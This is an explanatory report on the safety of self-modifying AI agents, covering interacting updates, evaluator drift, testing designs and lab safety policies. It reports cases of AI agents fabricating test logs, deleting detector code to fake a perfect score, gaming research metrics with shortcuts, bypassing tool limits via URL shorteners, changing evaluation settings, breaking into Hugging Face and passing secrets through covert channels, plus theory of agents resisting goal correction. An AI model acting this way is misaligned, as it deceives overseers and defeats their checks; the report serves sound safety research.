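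Gong and colleagues warn that similar failures can arise from shared exposure rather than inheritance, so finding the same habit in an agent's memory, skills and weights would not show that it passed from one to another. The workaround might have entered both the coding agent's note and its retrained model through the same badly scored repair task. In that case, deleting the note early would have left the model just as likely to skip the permission check.

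## What happens when the objective, the evaluator or the update rule also changes

A fixed scoring rule let the coding agent's workaround spread. Some systems can also change the rule that scores them, or the procedure that proposes and installs their changes. A bad note affects only the tasks that retrieve it or something derived from it, but a bad evaluator can affect every later change it scores, in any component.

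Gong and colleagues illustrate the difference with skills. An agent that keeps one unsafe repair skill endangers the tasks that use it, but if the agent revises its procedure for admitting skills so that new ones bypass the security check, the revision affects every skill it considers from then on. Suppose the agent proposes 200 skills a year, 10 of them unsafe, and the check catches 90% of the unsafe ones. About one unsafe skill gets in each year with the check, and ten get in without it. The agent's behavior doesn't change on the day of the revision, though. Gong and colleagues add that safety tests designed for the old procedure may not cover the kinds of changes the new one generates.

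### Would a rational agent change its own objective?

Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because they are more likely to be achieved if its future versions also pursue them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that it holds for only one of three agent designs.

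In their model, a *utility function* u gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and a *policy* π is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Each action has two parts: a move in the world, and a choice of the utility function or policy that the agent will use from the next step on. The agent picks the action with the highest expected total score, where a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The designs differ in how they calculate that total:

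- A *hedonistic* agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its current utility function, but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions, whatever it does to itself.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts its future actions from the policy it will actually have.

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess by typing its moves and is rewarded for legal moves and for winning. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. With invented numbers, suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent expects 0.5 per move if it keeps playing properly, a total of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If it types the command along with its next move, that move still earns 0.5, but the agent then has no reason to play well,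 and later moves earn 0.1 each under the original utility function.

| Design | Value of an action | Keep the function | Replace it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[u(next) + γV(current π)] | 5 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | E[u(current) + γV(current π)] | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | E[u(current) + γV(next π)] | 5 | 1.4 | Keeps it |

Here E is the expected value, and V is the value of everything after the next step, which each design calculates the same way. The realistic agent's 1.4 is 0.5 for the first move plus 0.9 for all later moves.

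The three theorems generalise the last column. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal whatever the agent does in the world, because it yields 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible total. An ignorant agent calculates the same value whether or not it modifies itself, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will switch only to policies that also act optimally by its original utility function, though it may still rewrite itself for other reasons, such as to run faster.

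In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent chooses its whole next policy, which is not divided into weights, prompts, tools and memory. A realistic agent would therefore take any interaction between those parts into account before changing them together, so in this idealised setting combined changes are no more dangerous than single ones.

That conclusion assumes that the agent knows which of its actions modify it and what each modification will do. It also assumes that neither the agent's beliefs about the world nor its utility functions depend on the modifications. The guarantee covers only the actions the agent takes, so a new policy could be bad in situations that the agent should never reach.

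The theorem also doesn't cover a more ordinary kind of cheating, which is tampering with the source of reward. A realistic chess agent would keep its utility function, but if that function counts rewards, the agent might still reprogram the chessboard to report wins. This case may matter more for present-day agents because their evaluator is usually a separate program that sends them a score. Tampering with that program is closer to reprogramming the chessboard than to adopting a new goal.

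Goal preservation is not always good. If the designers specified the utility function badly and want to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. It may also turn itself into an agent that no longer explores or no longer learns what people value, because exploring and learning can lower its expected score under its current utility function. Such an agent is the opposite of the teachable one that Wang and colleagues want.

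### Whether trained agents fit the theory

Today's language-model agents don't calculate these totals to choose their actions, and a trained model could resemble different designs in different situations. The agent that retrained its own model to repair an application, and removed a refusal as a side effect, looks most like the ignorant design.

The theory is a better guide to the search procedure around the model. Such a procedure might generate many versions of an agent and keep those with the highest scores. Some versions may include an edit to the evaluator. If the edited evaluator scores them instead of the old one, a version whose evaluator always gives full marks will score at least as high as any other version. The procedure then behaves like the hedonistic agent, even if no model in it has a higher score as its goal.

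Having the old evaluator score the edit removes that advantage. The Red Queen Gödel Machine uses its fixed set of examples for this purpose. The protection is only as good as those examples. An old evaluator that ignores permission checks will not penalize a new one for ignoring them too.

### What the evaluator lets through

The risk shift calculated earlier for training records also shows how far an evaluator favors harmful changes. Gong and colleagues write it as

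Δ = Σ pₖrₖ − Σ qₖrₖ,

where qₖ is candidate k's share of the proposals, pₖ is its share after selection, and rₖ is the harm rate of the agent if it installs that candidate, measured with a fixed test. In their example, two equally likely candidates have harm rates of 0.10 and 0.30, so the average proposal has a rate of 0.20. An evaluator that always keeps the second candidate installs a rate of 0.30, which is a shift of +0.10, or 10 percentage points. One that keeps the second candidate three times out of four produces a shift of 5 points, and one that always keeps the first produces a shift of −10.

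A changed evaluator can affect which other changes are kept. With the same numbers, if the present agent has a harm rate of 10%, the old evaluator would keep the first candidate and a revised evaluator would keep the second.

| | No further update | One further update |
|---|---|---|
| Old evaluator | 10% | 10% |
| Revised evaluator | 10% | 30% |

Revising the evaluator alone does not change the agent's current behaviour, and updating under the old evaluator leaves the harm rate at 10%. Updating under the revised evaluator raises it to 30%, so the interaction effect is 30 − 10 − 10 + 10 = 20 percentage points. The size of the effect is invented, but the left-hand column would look much the same for any evaluator that the agent does not use during its tasks, because such an evaluator affects behaviour only through the choice of a later update.

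To estimate the shift in a real system, the operator has to keep the rejected candidates and test them under the same conditions as the accepted ones, which means running agents that nobody intends to use. The estimate applies only to one kind of harm and one set of candidates. It also doesn't explain why the system proposed risky changes, or show that accepting them caused a later failure.

A changing evaluator also makes it harder to tell whether an agent is getting safer. Gong and colleagues distinguish *evaluator drift*, in which the criteria change, from the distortion that a fixed but biased evaluator can cause. A judge that has adapted to an agent's own output may become more lenient, while a stricter judge can make an unchanged agent look worse. Suppose an old and a new judge each measure the harm rate of the old and the new agent:

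| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 10% | 5% |
| New agent | 18% | 9% |

If each agent's rate were logged under the judge in use at the time, it would appear to improve slightly, from 10% to 9%. But under either judge alone, the rate rose by 80%. Gong and colleagues therefore recommend rescoring saved versions of the agent with both judges, as in this table.

Keeping the old judge forever is not enough, because it may miss new kinds of failure. Adding a second judge can help, but using a different model or prompt does not make it independent, since judges with similar training data may miss the same failures. An agent may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being evaluated.

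The pressures on an agent can shift even when its evaluator and update rule stay fixed. Gong and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents with fixed weights learned from repeated feedback on their tasks to pass confidential information to one another through covert channels. They did this even though they had explicit restrictions against it and a monitor was reading their messages.

### What automated research systems may change

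Systems that automate parts of AI research differ widely in what they can rewrite. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) and *Hyperagents* (2026) draw on the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help. Both replace the proof with tests.

| System | What it may change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The code of a coding agent, including the code it uses to edit itself | The language model and the benchmark that scores each version |
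| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the procedure that proposes changes to it | The language model and the scoring of tasks |
| HSI | The scaffold and the strategy for rewriting it | The language model, the program that carries out changes to the strategy, the scoring and the division of the data |
| HASE | The model's weights, its prompts, memory and retrieval, and parts of its local evaluator | The real-world evaluator |
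| Automated alignment researchers | Experiments and methods for training other models | Their own weights, the research problem and the scoring |

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents and builds new ones from them. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Because the agents are themselves coding agents, getting better at the benchmark can also make them better at rewriting themselves. Humans still control the outer procedure. Hyperagents can edit more of that procedure. In experiments, the system added persistent memory and performance tracking to itself, and these additions also helped it improve in other domains.

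*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (HSI; Zhou, 2026) uses one language model at three levels. At the lowest level, the model plays text-based games inside a scaffold. At the middle level, it rewrites the scaffold, and at the top level, it rewrites the strategy for rewriting it, including how to choose which versions to build on. Each round begins with a written hypothesis about what the next rewrite will improve, along with a result that would disprove it.

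Zhou kept the program that runs the top level fixed so that the system could not rewrite itself without limit. The final scaffolds scored 15 to 39 points higher than the initial ones on four groups of games, but did not improve on a much harder game. Zhou attributes this to the model's limits and to feedback that gave it too little to learn from. The scores measure only performance, and the gains combine the effects of a new scaffold and a new strategy.

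*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (HASE, 2026) goes furthest in changing the evaluator. It uses reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model both to solve problems and to edit its own scaffold. A local evaluator gives a proxy score, and a real-world evaluator gives the score that counts as correct. The model can edit its prompts and memory to improve the search, but it repairs the local evaluator only when the two scores diverge.

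In circle packing, for example, circles must fit into a space without overlapping. A local evaluator with a rounding error might accept a slight overlap that the real-world evaluator rejects. The disagreement would reveal the fault, which the model could then fix. On circle packing and a related problem about triangles, HASE repaired faulty evaluation code and then reached state-of-the-art results, so giving a system access to its evaluator can be useful.

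The method needs a second evaluator that people can trust, which is easy to supply in geometry but harder to supply for the coding agent that skips a permission check. If both evaluators count only finished repairs, their scores will agree and HASE's rule will detect no problem.

The automated alignment researchers are copies of Anthropic's model Claude that propose and run experiments on how to train other models safely. They do not modify themselves. A method they discover could shape a later Claude, but only if people decided to adopt it.

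### Systems that altered or gamed their scores

The best-known case of tampering comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its developers noticed that agents sometimes invented the output of their tools, including logs of passing tests that they had never run. They asked the system to fix this and measured its progress with markers that the agent's code wrote whenever it actually used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, although the developers had explicitly told the system not to do this. TheDGM's change disabled the detector without fixing the problem.

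The agent could not change the function that calculated the score, but that function relied on logs produced by the agent's own code. A list of fixed components can therefore be misleading. An evaluator is fixed only if everything it reads is also outside the agent's control, and a tool or logging routine may be part of both the scaffold and the evaluator. The developers found the tampering because they had kept a record of every change.

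The automated alignment researchers, which were copies of Claude, gamed their scores without changing any part of the evaluator. Anthropic asked them how a strong model could best learn from a weaker model's answers, and scored each method by how much of the performance gap between the two models it recovered. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in a week. The copies of Claude recovered 97% in five more days.

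Some of their other entries were shortcuts. On mathematics problems, one copy noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On a coding task, another copy ran the code to find out whether it worked, although the strong model was supposed to learn this from the teacher. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but locking the evaluator would not have prevented either shortcut.

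In July 2026, OpenAI agents changed evaluation settings on the company's own systems.

These cases show that current systems can corrupt or exploit their own scores. They don't show how often this happens or how the false scores affected later changes to other components. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the obvious danger is that a version with a false perfect score would become the parent of many others. That would be the compounding in the invented table above, but to measure it, researchers would have to compare the run with one in which the detector stayed intact.

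### How far this has reached inside laboratories

The largest self-improving systems today are AI companies, where people and models build the next model together. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the figure in September. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so it isn't independent of the systems it describes.

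METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted on the grounds that it could help other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

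The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's overall range as about 1.3 to 3. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop the pace from rising further.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling implies a much greater speed-up of the researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Progress depends on both computing power and methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power for experiments stays the same, the rate of discovery grows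 with the square root of labour. Discovering methods 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

Cotra raises this to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally.

Cotra also considers what would happen if the acceleration "compounds", meaning that faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. This is growth over time rather than an interaction effect, and none of these figures measures safety. They still matter for combined changes, because a company that improves its models twice as fast has half as long to test the same amount of progress. The Decoder reports that Anthropic describes a scenario of full self-improvement in which rare cases of misalignment compound,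 becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Whether people still control the loop

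Sceptics reply that people still choose the objectives and approve the releases, so the loop is not closed. On this view, heavy use of Claude speeds up a company's research but does not turn the company into a machine that rewrites its own goals. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gives a reason why people may be hard to remove from the loop. Recent gains are concentrated in tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. There is no such check for choosing what to study, but every self-improvement loop needs some signal to stand in for human judgment.

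Salvaggio cites an experiment in which agents received research questions from unpublished papers and had to design and run their own studies. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents could build the technical setup for an experiment, but they made poor use of feedback and did not abandon approaches that were clearly failing.

That weakness may not last. The Next Web also reports a test of Claude's choices at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Matching people on single steps is still much less than being able to decide which questions are worth asking.

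Human approval is a safeguard, but its strength depends on the evidence that people see. If models write the tests, run them and summarise the results, a person can approve every release and still be relying on an evaluator that has changed. Gong and colleagues therefore want the power to approve a change to stay with an authority that the change cannot modify or replace. The number of changes also matters, because a reviewer who reads ten a week can examine each one more closely than a reviewer who reads a thousand.

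*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys research up to September on whether each self-improvement helps produce the next. Existing studies show that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but they do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. Wen names interacting updates as one of the central constraints, along with feedback quality and independent validation.

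METR's assessment appeared five weeks later and makes acceleration more plausible than it was when Wen wrote. But METR estimated a faster pace at one company over about a year, with people taking part throughout. A pace that doubled and then stayed constant would fit that evidence as well as one that keeps rising, but a rising pace would leave much less time to check an evaluator before the next model depends on it.

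## Whether tests of one change at a time can miss joint effects

A company has to choose which versions of an agent to test before it lets the next version build on the latest changes. Most safety experiments on self-modifying agents change only one component in each agent, so they cannot detect the joint effects of several changes.

Suppose an agent carries out 2% of harmful requests, and 3% after a change to any one of its five components. If the effects add up, the agent will carry out 7% after all five changes. But the rate could also be 60% or 1%, and testing the original agent and each change alone would give the same six results.

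### Which versions to test

An agent with five components, each either changed or unchanged, has 2⁵ = 32 possible versions. Testing one change at a time covers only the unchanged agent and the five versions with a single change. It leaves out the other 26, including the ten with two changes, so it cannot estimate whether or how any pair of changes interacts.

A *full factorial design* tests all 32 versions. Statisticians often use a *fractional factorial design* instead, which tests a carefully chosen subset. For five changes, one such subset is the 16 versions with an even number of changes (none, two or four). The table sorts these versions by whether the weights (W) and the memory (M) have changed. The other letters stand for changes to prompts (P), tools (T) and objective (O).

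| | Memory unchanged | Memory changed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights unchanged | none, PT, PO, TO | MP, MT, MO, MPTO |
| Weights changed | WP, WT, WO, WPTO | WM, WMPT, WMPO, WMTO |

To estimate the interaction between weights and memory, a tester averages the four rates in each cell and puts the averages into the usual formula. The other three changes do not distort the result, because each is present in two of the four versions in every cell. Interactions between any two of those three also cancel, because each pair is present together in exactly one version per cell. The tester can re-sort the same 16 rates for any other pair, or compare the eight versions that have a given change with the eight that lack it.

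The 16 rates are just enough to estimate one starting level, five separate effects and ten pairwise interactions. They can't also estimate interactions among three or more changes, so the design works only if those are negligible. Suppose that changing prompts, tools and objective together adds 20 percentage points of harm beyond what their separate and pairwise effects predict. Only WPTO and MPTO contain all three changes, and each raises the average of its cell by 5 points. The formula subtracts both averages, so the tester finds an interaction of −10 points between weights and memory that doesn't exist.

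This could happen with real agents, since Zhang and colleagues found sets of three updates that were unsafe only when all three were present.

Software testers face a similar problem with programs that have hundreds of settings, and one of their tools is the *covering array*. A pairwise covering array is a list of tests in which every pair of settings appears in all its combinations at least once. For five on-off changes, six tests are enough: the original agent and the versions WMO, WPO, WPT, PTM and TMO. Any two changes occur together in at least one version, and each also occurs in a version without the other. Testing one change at a time also takes six versions, but none of them combines two changes.

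| Changes in the version | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All versions | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 32 |
| One change at a time | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Fractional factorial | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 16 |
| Pairwise covering array | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The case for covering arrays rests on studies of how many factors it takes to make software fail. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compared failure records from medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. A single factor triggered 29% to 68% of the failures, depending on the software. One or two factors triggered 70% to 97%, and no failure needed more than six. If agents behaved like these programs, testing one change at a time would miss a large share of failures, and testing pairs of changes would catch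 most of them.

It is unclear how far this carries over to agents. Conventional software usually fails every time the triggering conditions occur, but an agent may misbehave in only one run out of twenty, so each version in the array needs many runs. A covering array also doesn't identify which changes cause a problem. If WPT is unsafe, the cause may be any one of its three changes, any pair of them, or all three together. The third change could also hide a dangerous pair, for example if the new prompt in WPT included an instruction not to use a risky tool.

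All these designs assume that the tester can turn each change on or off, which is not always possible. A skill written for a new tool will not run without that tool, and newly trained weights may produce tool calls that the old scaffold rejects. Changed memories can also contain very different notes, so a result for one may not apply to another.

### How many runs it takes

Estimating an interaction takes far more data than estimating a single effect. Suppose a tester runs each version 100 times and the rates are all near 10%. The standard error of each rate, which is the typical size of the chance error, is then

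√(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

The interaction effect combines four such rates, each with a standard error of 3 points. Their errors don't cancel when the formula subtracts one rate from another, so the combined standard error is √(3² + 3² + 3² + 3²) = 6 points. An estimate usually has to be about twice its standard error, or about 12 points here, to count as more than chance. The test would miss a true interaction of 12 points about half the time, and smaller ones more often. The interaction would have to be about 17 points for an 80% chance of detection.

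Some of the interactions measured in prompts and training were above 20 points, large enough to show up in a test of this size. But the invented agent from earlier, with rates of 2%, 5%, 6% and 12%, has an interaction effect of only 3 points. Detecting an effect that small 80% of the time would take about 2,000 runs of each of the four versions, or 8,000 in all. Detecting the 4 points that the memory store adds on its own would take about 370 runs of each of two versions. A tester could therefore measure every separate change reliably and still know almost nothing about how the changes combine.

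The fractional factorial design uses its runs efficiently. With 100 runs of each of the 16 versions, every cell in the table above contains 400 runs, which brings the standard error of an interaction down to 3 points. If a tester instead spent the same 1,600 runs on the original agent, the five versions with one change and the ten with two, each interaction estimate would depend on only four versions, and its standard error would still be 6 points. Matching the factorial design's precision this way would take 6,400 runs.

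Testing ten pairs also raises the risk of a false alarm. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of showing an interaction that isn't there, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

To learn about a *kind* of change, a developer has to repeat the change as well as the test. Training one agent and testing it 1,000 times gives a precise measurement of only that agent. A second round of the same training might produce weights that behave differently, and an agent that builds its memory twice will not write the same notes.

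Severe harms may be too rare to measure this way. An agent that does nothing catastrophic in 100 runs could still have a catastrophic failure rate of up to about 3%. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000 for the original agent and for the agent with either change alone, but 4 in 10,000 with both changes. Detecting the interaction would take about 60,000 runs of each version. Testers can use tasks that provoke harm more often, as Liang and colleagues did with memories, but the interaction may be larger or smaller on those tasks than in ordinary use.

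### Testing the finished agent

An operator might reasonably argue for testing only the version of the agent that people will use, with its particular combination of weights, prompts, tools, memory and objective. Testing that version includes every interaction among its parts, even a five-way interaction that nobody has thought of. It also takes fewer runs, since running one version 2,000 times is less than the 3,200 runs needed to test 32 versions 100 times each.

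For an agent that stops changing, this is largely right. Testing the finished agent is also the right way to look for behaviour that arises only when a model uses a particular tool. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Testing the model without that tool could not have revealed this behaviour.

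But when an agent modifies itself, a test of the finished agent is current only until the next update. If an evaluation takes two weeks and the agent makes ten changes a day, the results describe the agent as it was 140 changes earlier. The operator can test again before each update, which is the step-by-step gating described earlier, or freeze the agent between evaluations and lose much of the benefit of self-improvement.

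The 32 combinations understate the number of possible versions because the order of changes can matter. Five changes can occur in 120 orders, and counting every sequence of zero to five different changes gives 326 possible histories. A test of one finished agent covers one of these histories. If the operator later restarts the agent from its original state and lets it improve again, it may follow a different history, and the earlier result may not hold.

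A test at one moment can also miss an influence that is present but inactive, such as a stored note that no test request retrieves. Chen, Feng and colleagues argue that attack success rates and counts of blocked actions record only local outcomes, so they don't show whether a safeguard stopped one event or somebody repaired the cause. They recommend checking safety when an update enters the agent and again when the updated agent uses it.

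When the finished agent fails its test, the operator also has to decide which changes to undo, and the test alone doesn't show which. Undoing all of them would be safe but would discard the useful ones, and choosing which changes to keep requires some of the comparisons that testing the finished agent was supposed to avoid.

### Following an agent while it changes

Gong and colleagues propose experiments that follow an agent over time. In the main one, two copies of the agent start from the same state. One keeps evolving normally, while the experimenter freezes one channel of change in the other, for example by blocking new memories. After h rounds of updates, the experimenter measures both with the same outside evaluator. The effect of the channel is

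Γ = E[g(evolving copy after h rounds) − g(frozen copy after h rounds)],

where g is a measure of risk and E is the average over repeated runs.

The experimenter can isolate the effect of updating by giving both copies the same recorded series of tasks. If each copy instead keeps interacting with its own users and files, the comparison also includes how different behaviour leads to different experiences, which Gong and colleagues point out is a separate effect. For example, an agent whose memory makes it bolder might attract riskier requests, and only the interactive experiment would capture that.

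This design avoids the main fault of a one-change-at-a-time test because it keeps every other channel active. But it does not measure the interaction between two channels either. For example, the invented agent reaches 12% when it can both train itself and build a memory. With memory frozen it reaches 5%, so building a memory adds 7 points for an agent that also trains. With training frozen it reaches 6%, so training adds 6 points for an agent that also builds a memory.

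These two effects sum to 13 points, although the agent's rate rose by only 10, from 2% to 12%. The extra 3 points are the interaction effect, which both comparisons include. An experimenter can identify it only with a further copy in which both channels are frozen:

I = 12 − 5 − 6 + 2 = 3.

With five channels, freezing one at a time means testing the fully evolving agent and five copies with four active channels each. The experimenter would need ten more copies, each with two channels frozen, to measure every pairwise interaction. Even then, the results would describe how two channels interact while the other three are active, and the two may interact differently in the original agent.

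A smaller experiment combines both kinds of one-at-a-time test and takes 12 versions. Suppose a new memory adds 4 points to the original agent but 15 points to an agent that already has the other four changes. All the interactions that involve memory then total 11 points. The experimenter would not know which interactions are responsible, and a total of zero could mean that a harmful interaction and a protective one cancel out. But a large total would show which change to study in the next few thousand runs.

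If the channels feed one another, freezing one also changes the others. An agent that can't write notes will produce different training records, so its weights will also turn out differently. The frozen-channel comparison includes this carryover in the effect of memory, which is what an operator needs when deciding whether to allow memory at all. To learn how the finished memory and the finished weights work together, the experimenter would have to swap parts between the final agents, as Qi and colleagues suggested for performance.

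Gong and colleagues propose a *source-removal experiment* to study carryover directly. The experimenter lets the agent adapt normally, then introduces a controlled disturbance, such as misleading feedback, and allows further updates to absorb it. The experimenter then removes the source of the disturbance, leaves the agent otherwise unchanged, and measures the remaining risk. Finally, the experimenter repairs the agent or restores an earlier version, then lets it adapt further to see whether the problem returns and whether the agent has kept its useful abilities.

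Suppose a coding agent skips a permission check in 2% of repairs. After it stores a note recommending the shortcut and goes through several updates, the rate is 20%. If deleting the note lowers the rate only to 14%, then 12 of the 18 added points no longer depend on the note. They may now come from a skill, a workflow or the weights. The experimenter also has to keep the agent from encountering the shortcut again in its ordinary work, because renewed exposure would look the same as a lasting effect.

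Both experiments need a stable standard of comparison, so Gong and colleagues recommend rescoring saved versions of the agent with a fixed evaluator. A newly discovered kind of failure may have existed for months before anyone looked for it, so testers shouldn't blame the latest update unless the saved earlier versions pass the same test. Testers should also compare rates, not just the number of incidents. An agent that causes 20 harmful incidents in 500 tasks one month and 40 in 1,000 the next is handling more tasks, but it is no more dangerous per task.

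The paper describes these methods but reports no experiments that use them. It lists preserving safety under *composed updates* (updates to different parts that build on one another) as an open problem. Researchers do not know which safety properties can hold throughout a mixed sequence of updates, which can at least be kept from declining by more than a set amount, or what assumptions either result requires. Preserving performance does not ensure safety, because an agent may still solve every task it could before while ignoring a constraint it used to respect.

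There is also no good way to tell how much a search for new failures has missed, because, as Gong and colleagues note, the number of unknown failures can't be observed. If testers find 12 dangerous combinations, they can't know whether there are 15 in total or 500.

### What triggers a new evaluation

AI companies' safety policies tie most evaluations to model releases. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, which describes tests of the model's abilities and safety. It also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks.

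The policy has also provided for updates between reports. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* accuses the company of failing to publish one for that model and quotes the rule as it stood in spring 2026. Under that rule, if Anthropic released a model "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it had to publish a discussion of how that model's capabilities and propensities changed the analysis. Anthropic (2026) says version 3.3, from May, refined its approach to such updates on individual models, and Anthropic lists version 3.4, in effect since July 8, as the latest.

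The spring wording applies only when a new model is released, so an agent that writes new tools or builds a memory around an existing model would not trigger it, however much the agent's behaviour changed. The regular Risk Report could still cover the change, but perhaps only months later. Anthropic's 2024 policy was broader in this respect. It called for a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated, and those methods could include better scaffolds.

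Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also covers unreleased models and describes a review before a model is used inside the company. The report lists as a limitation of its analysis the possibility that some forms of context-dependent misalignment are harder to find and more harmful than expected. Notes and skills are part of a model's context, so an agent that writes its own could create conditions that the evaluation never included.

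The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly calls for a risk assessment before a frontier model's first external deployment. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. A large change to the tools might qualify if it led to either of these. A change that weakened refusals without affecting performance would fit the wording less well.

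The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is more explicit about changes outside the model itself. It covers agentic systems that substantially advance what AI can do, including important ones used only inside the company. It also covers significant changes in how an existing model is deployed, such as major new features, if they make the earlier safety reports inapplicable. New tools or a new scaffold could therefore trigger an evaluation even if the weights stay the same. These rules may change, because Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

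A developer can partly make up for a trigger that ignores tools by testing each model with the best tools available. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI judged that its model Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that "with the right tools and access" it could discover new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without anyone directing it. The designation applies to the model, but it already allows for tools that a particular user may not have. This approach helps when testing capabilities, since a better tool that appears later may add little to what the testers assumed. It is less useful for testing an agent's willingness to do harm, because nobody can choose in advance the worst memory that an agent might write for itself.

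The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering the whole agent. Published in July 2025, it is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires a company to update its report on a model if the company has reason to think that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. Examples include material changes in the model's capabilities, propensities or access to resources, which might come from further training or additional tools, and material changes in how the model is used or built into larger systems.

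Those examples do not include memory, although a memory that materially changed a model's behaviour would fit the general wording. A model's provider knows when it releases new weights, but it may not notice changes in memory, because customers may run agents that accumulate notes and skills on their own computers. The provider might not learn that one of these agents had become dangerous until after a serious incident, which is another of the code's triggers.

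Close monitoring can fill some of the gap between evaluations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safeguards for each stage of a model's life, with isolated environments during research, alignment tests and monitoring during internal use, and further protections after release. Monitoring can catch harmful behaviour from a combination that nobody tested, if the monitor can recognise it. It also takes a lot of computing. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

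Rules that require an evaluation only after a "material" or "significant" change can miss the effects of combined changes. If a company judges each change separately, fifty small changes may never trigger an evaluation. A pair like Bob's new permission and the added account in Zhang and colleagues' bank example may not trigger one either, since each looks like routine maintenance. A rule would catch such cases more reliably if it required a new full evaluation whenever a set number of changes had been made since the last one, or whenever two different components had changed.

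The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, expects self-improvement to proceed through compounding gains in models, tools and the software that coordinates agents. It says there is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause in development. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to identify practical risk thresholds and set out who should respond when a system crosses one.

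In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. A rule based on configurations suits combined changes better than a threshold for any single update. For instance, such a rule could apply to every agent that can change both its weights and the evaluator that approves new weights, even before it has changed either.
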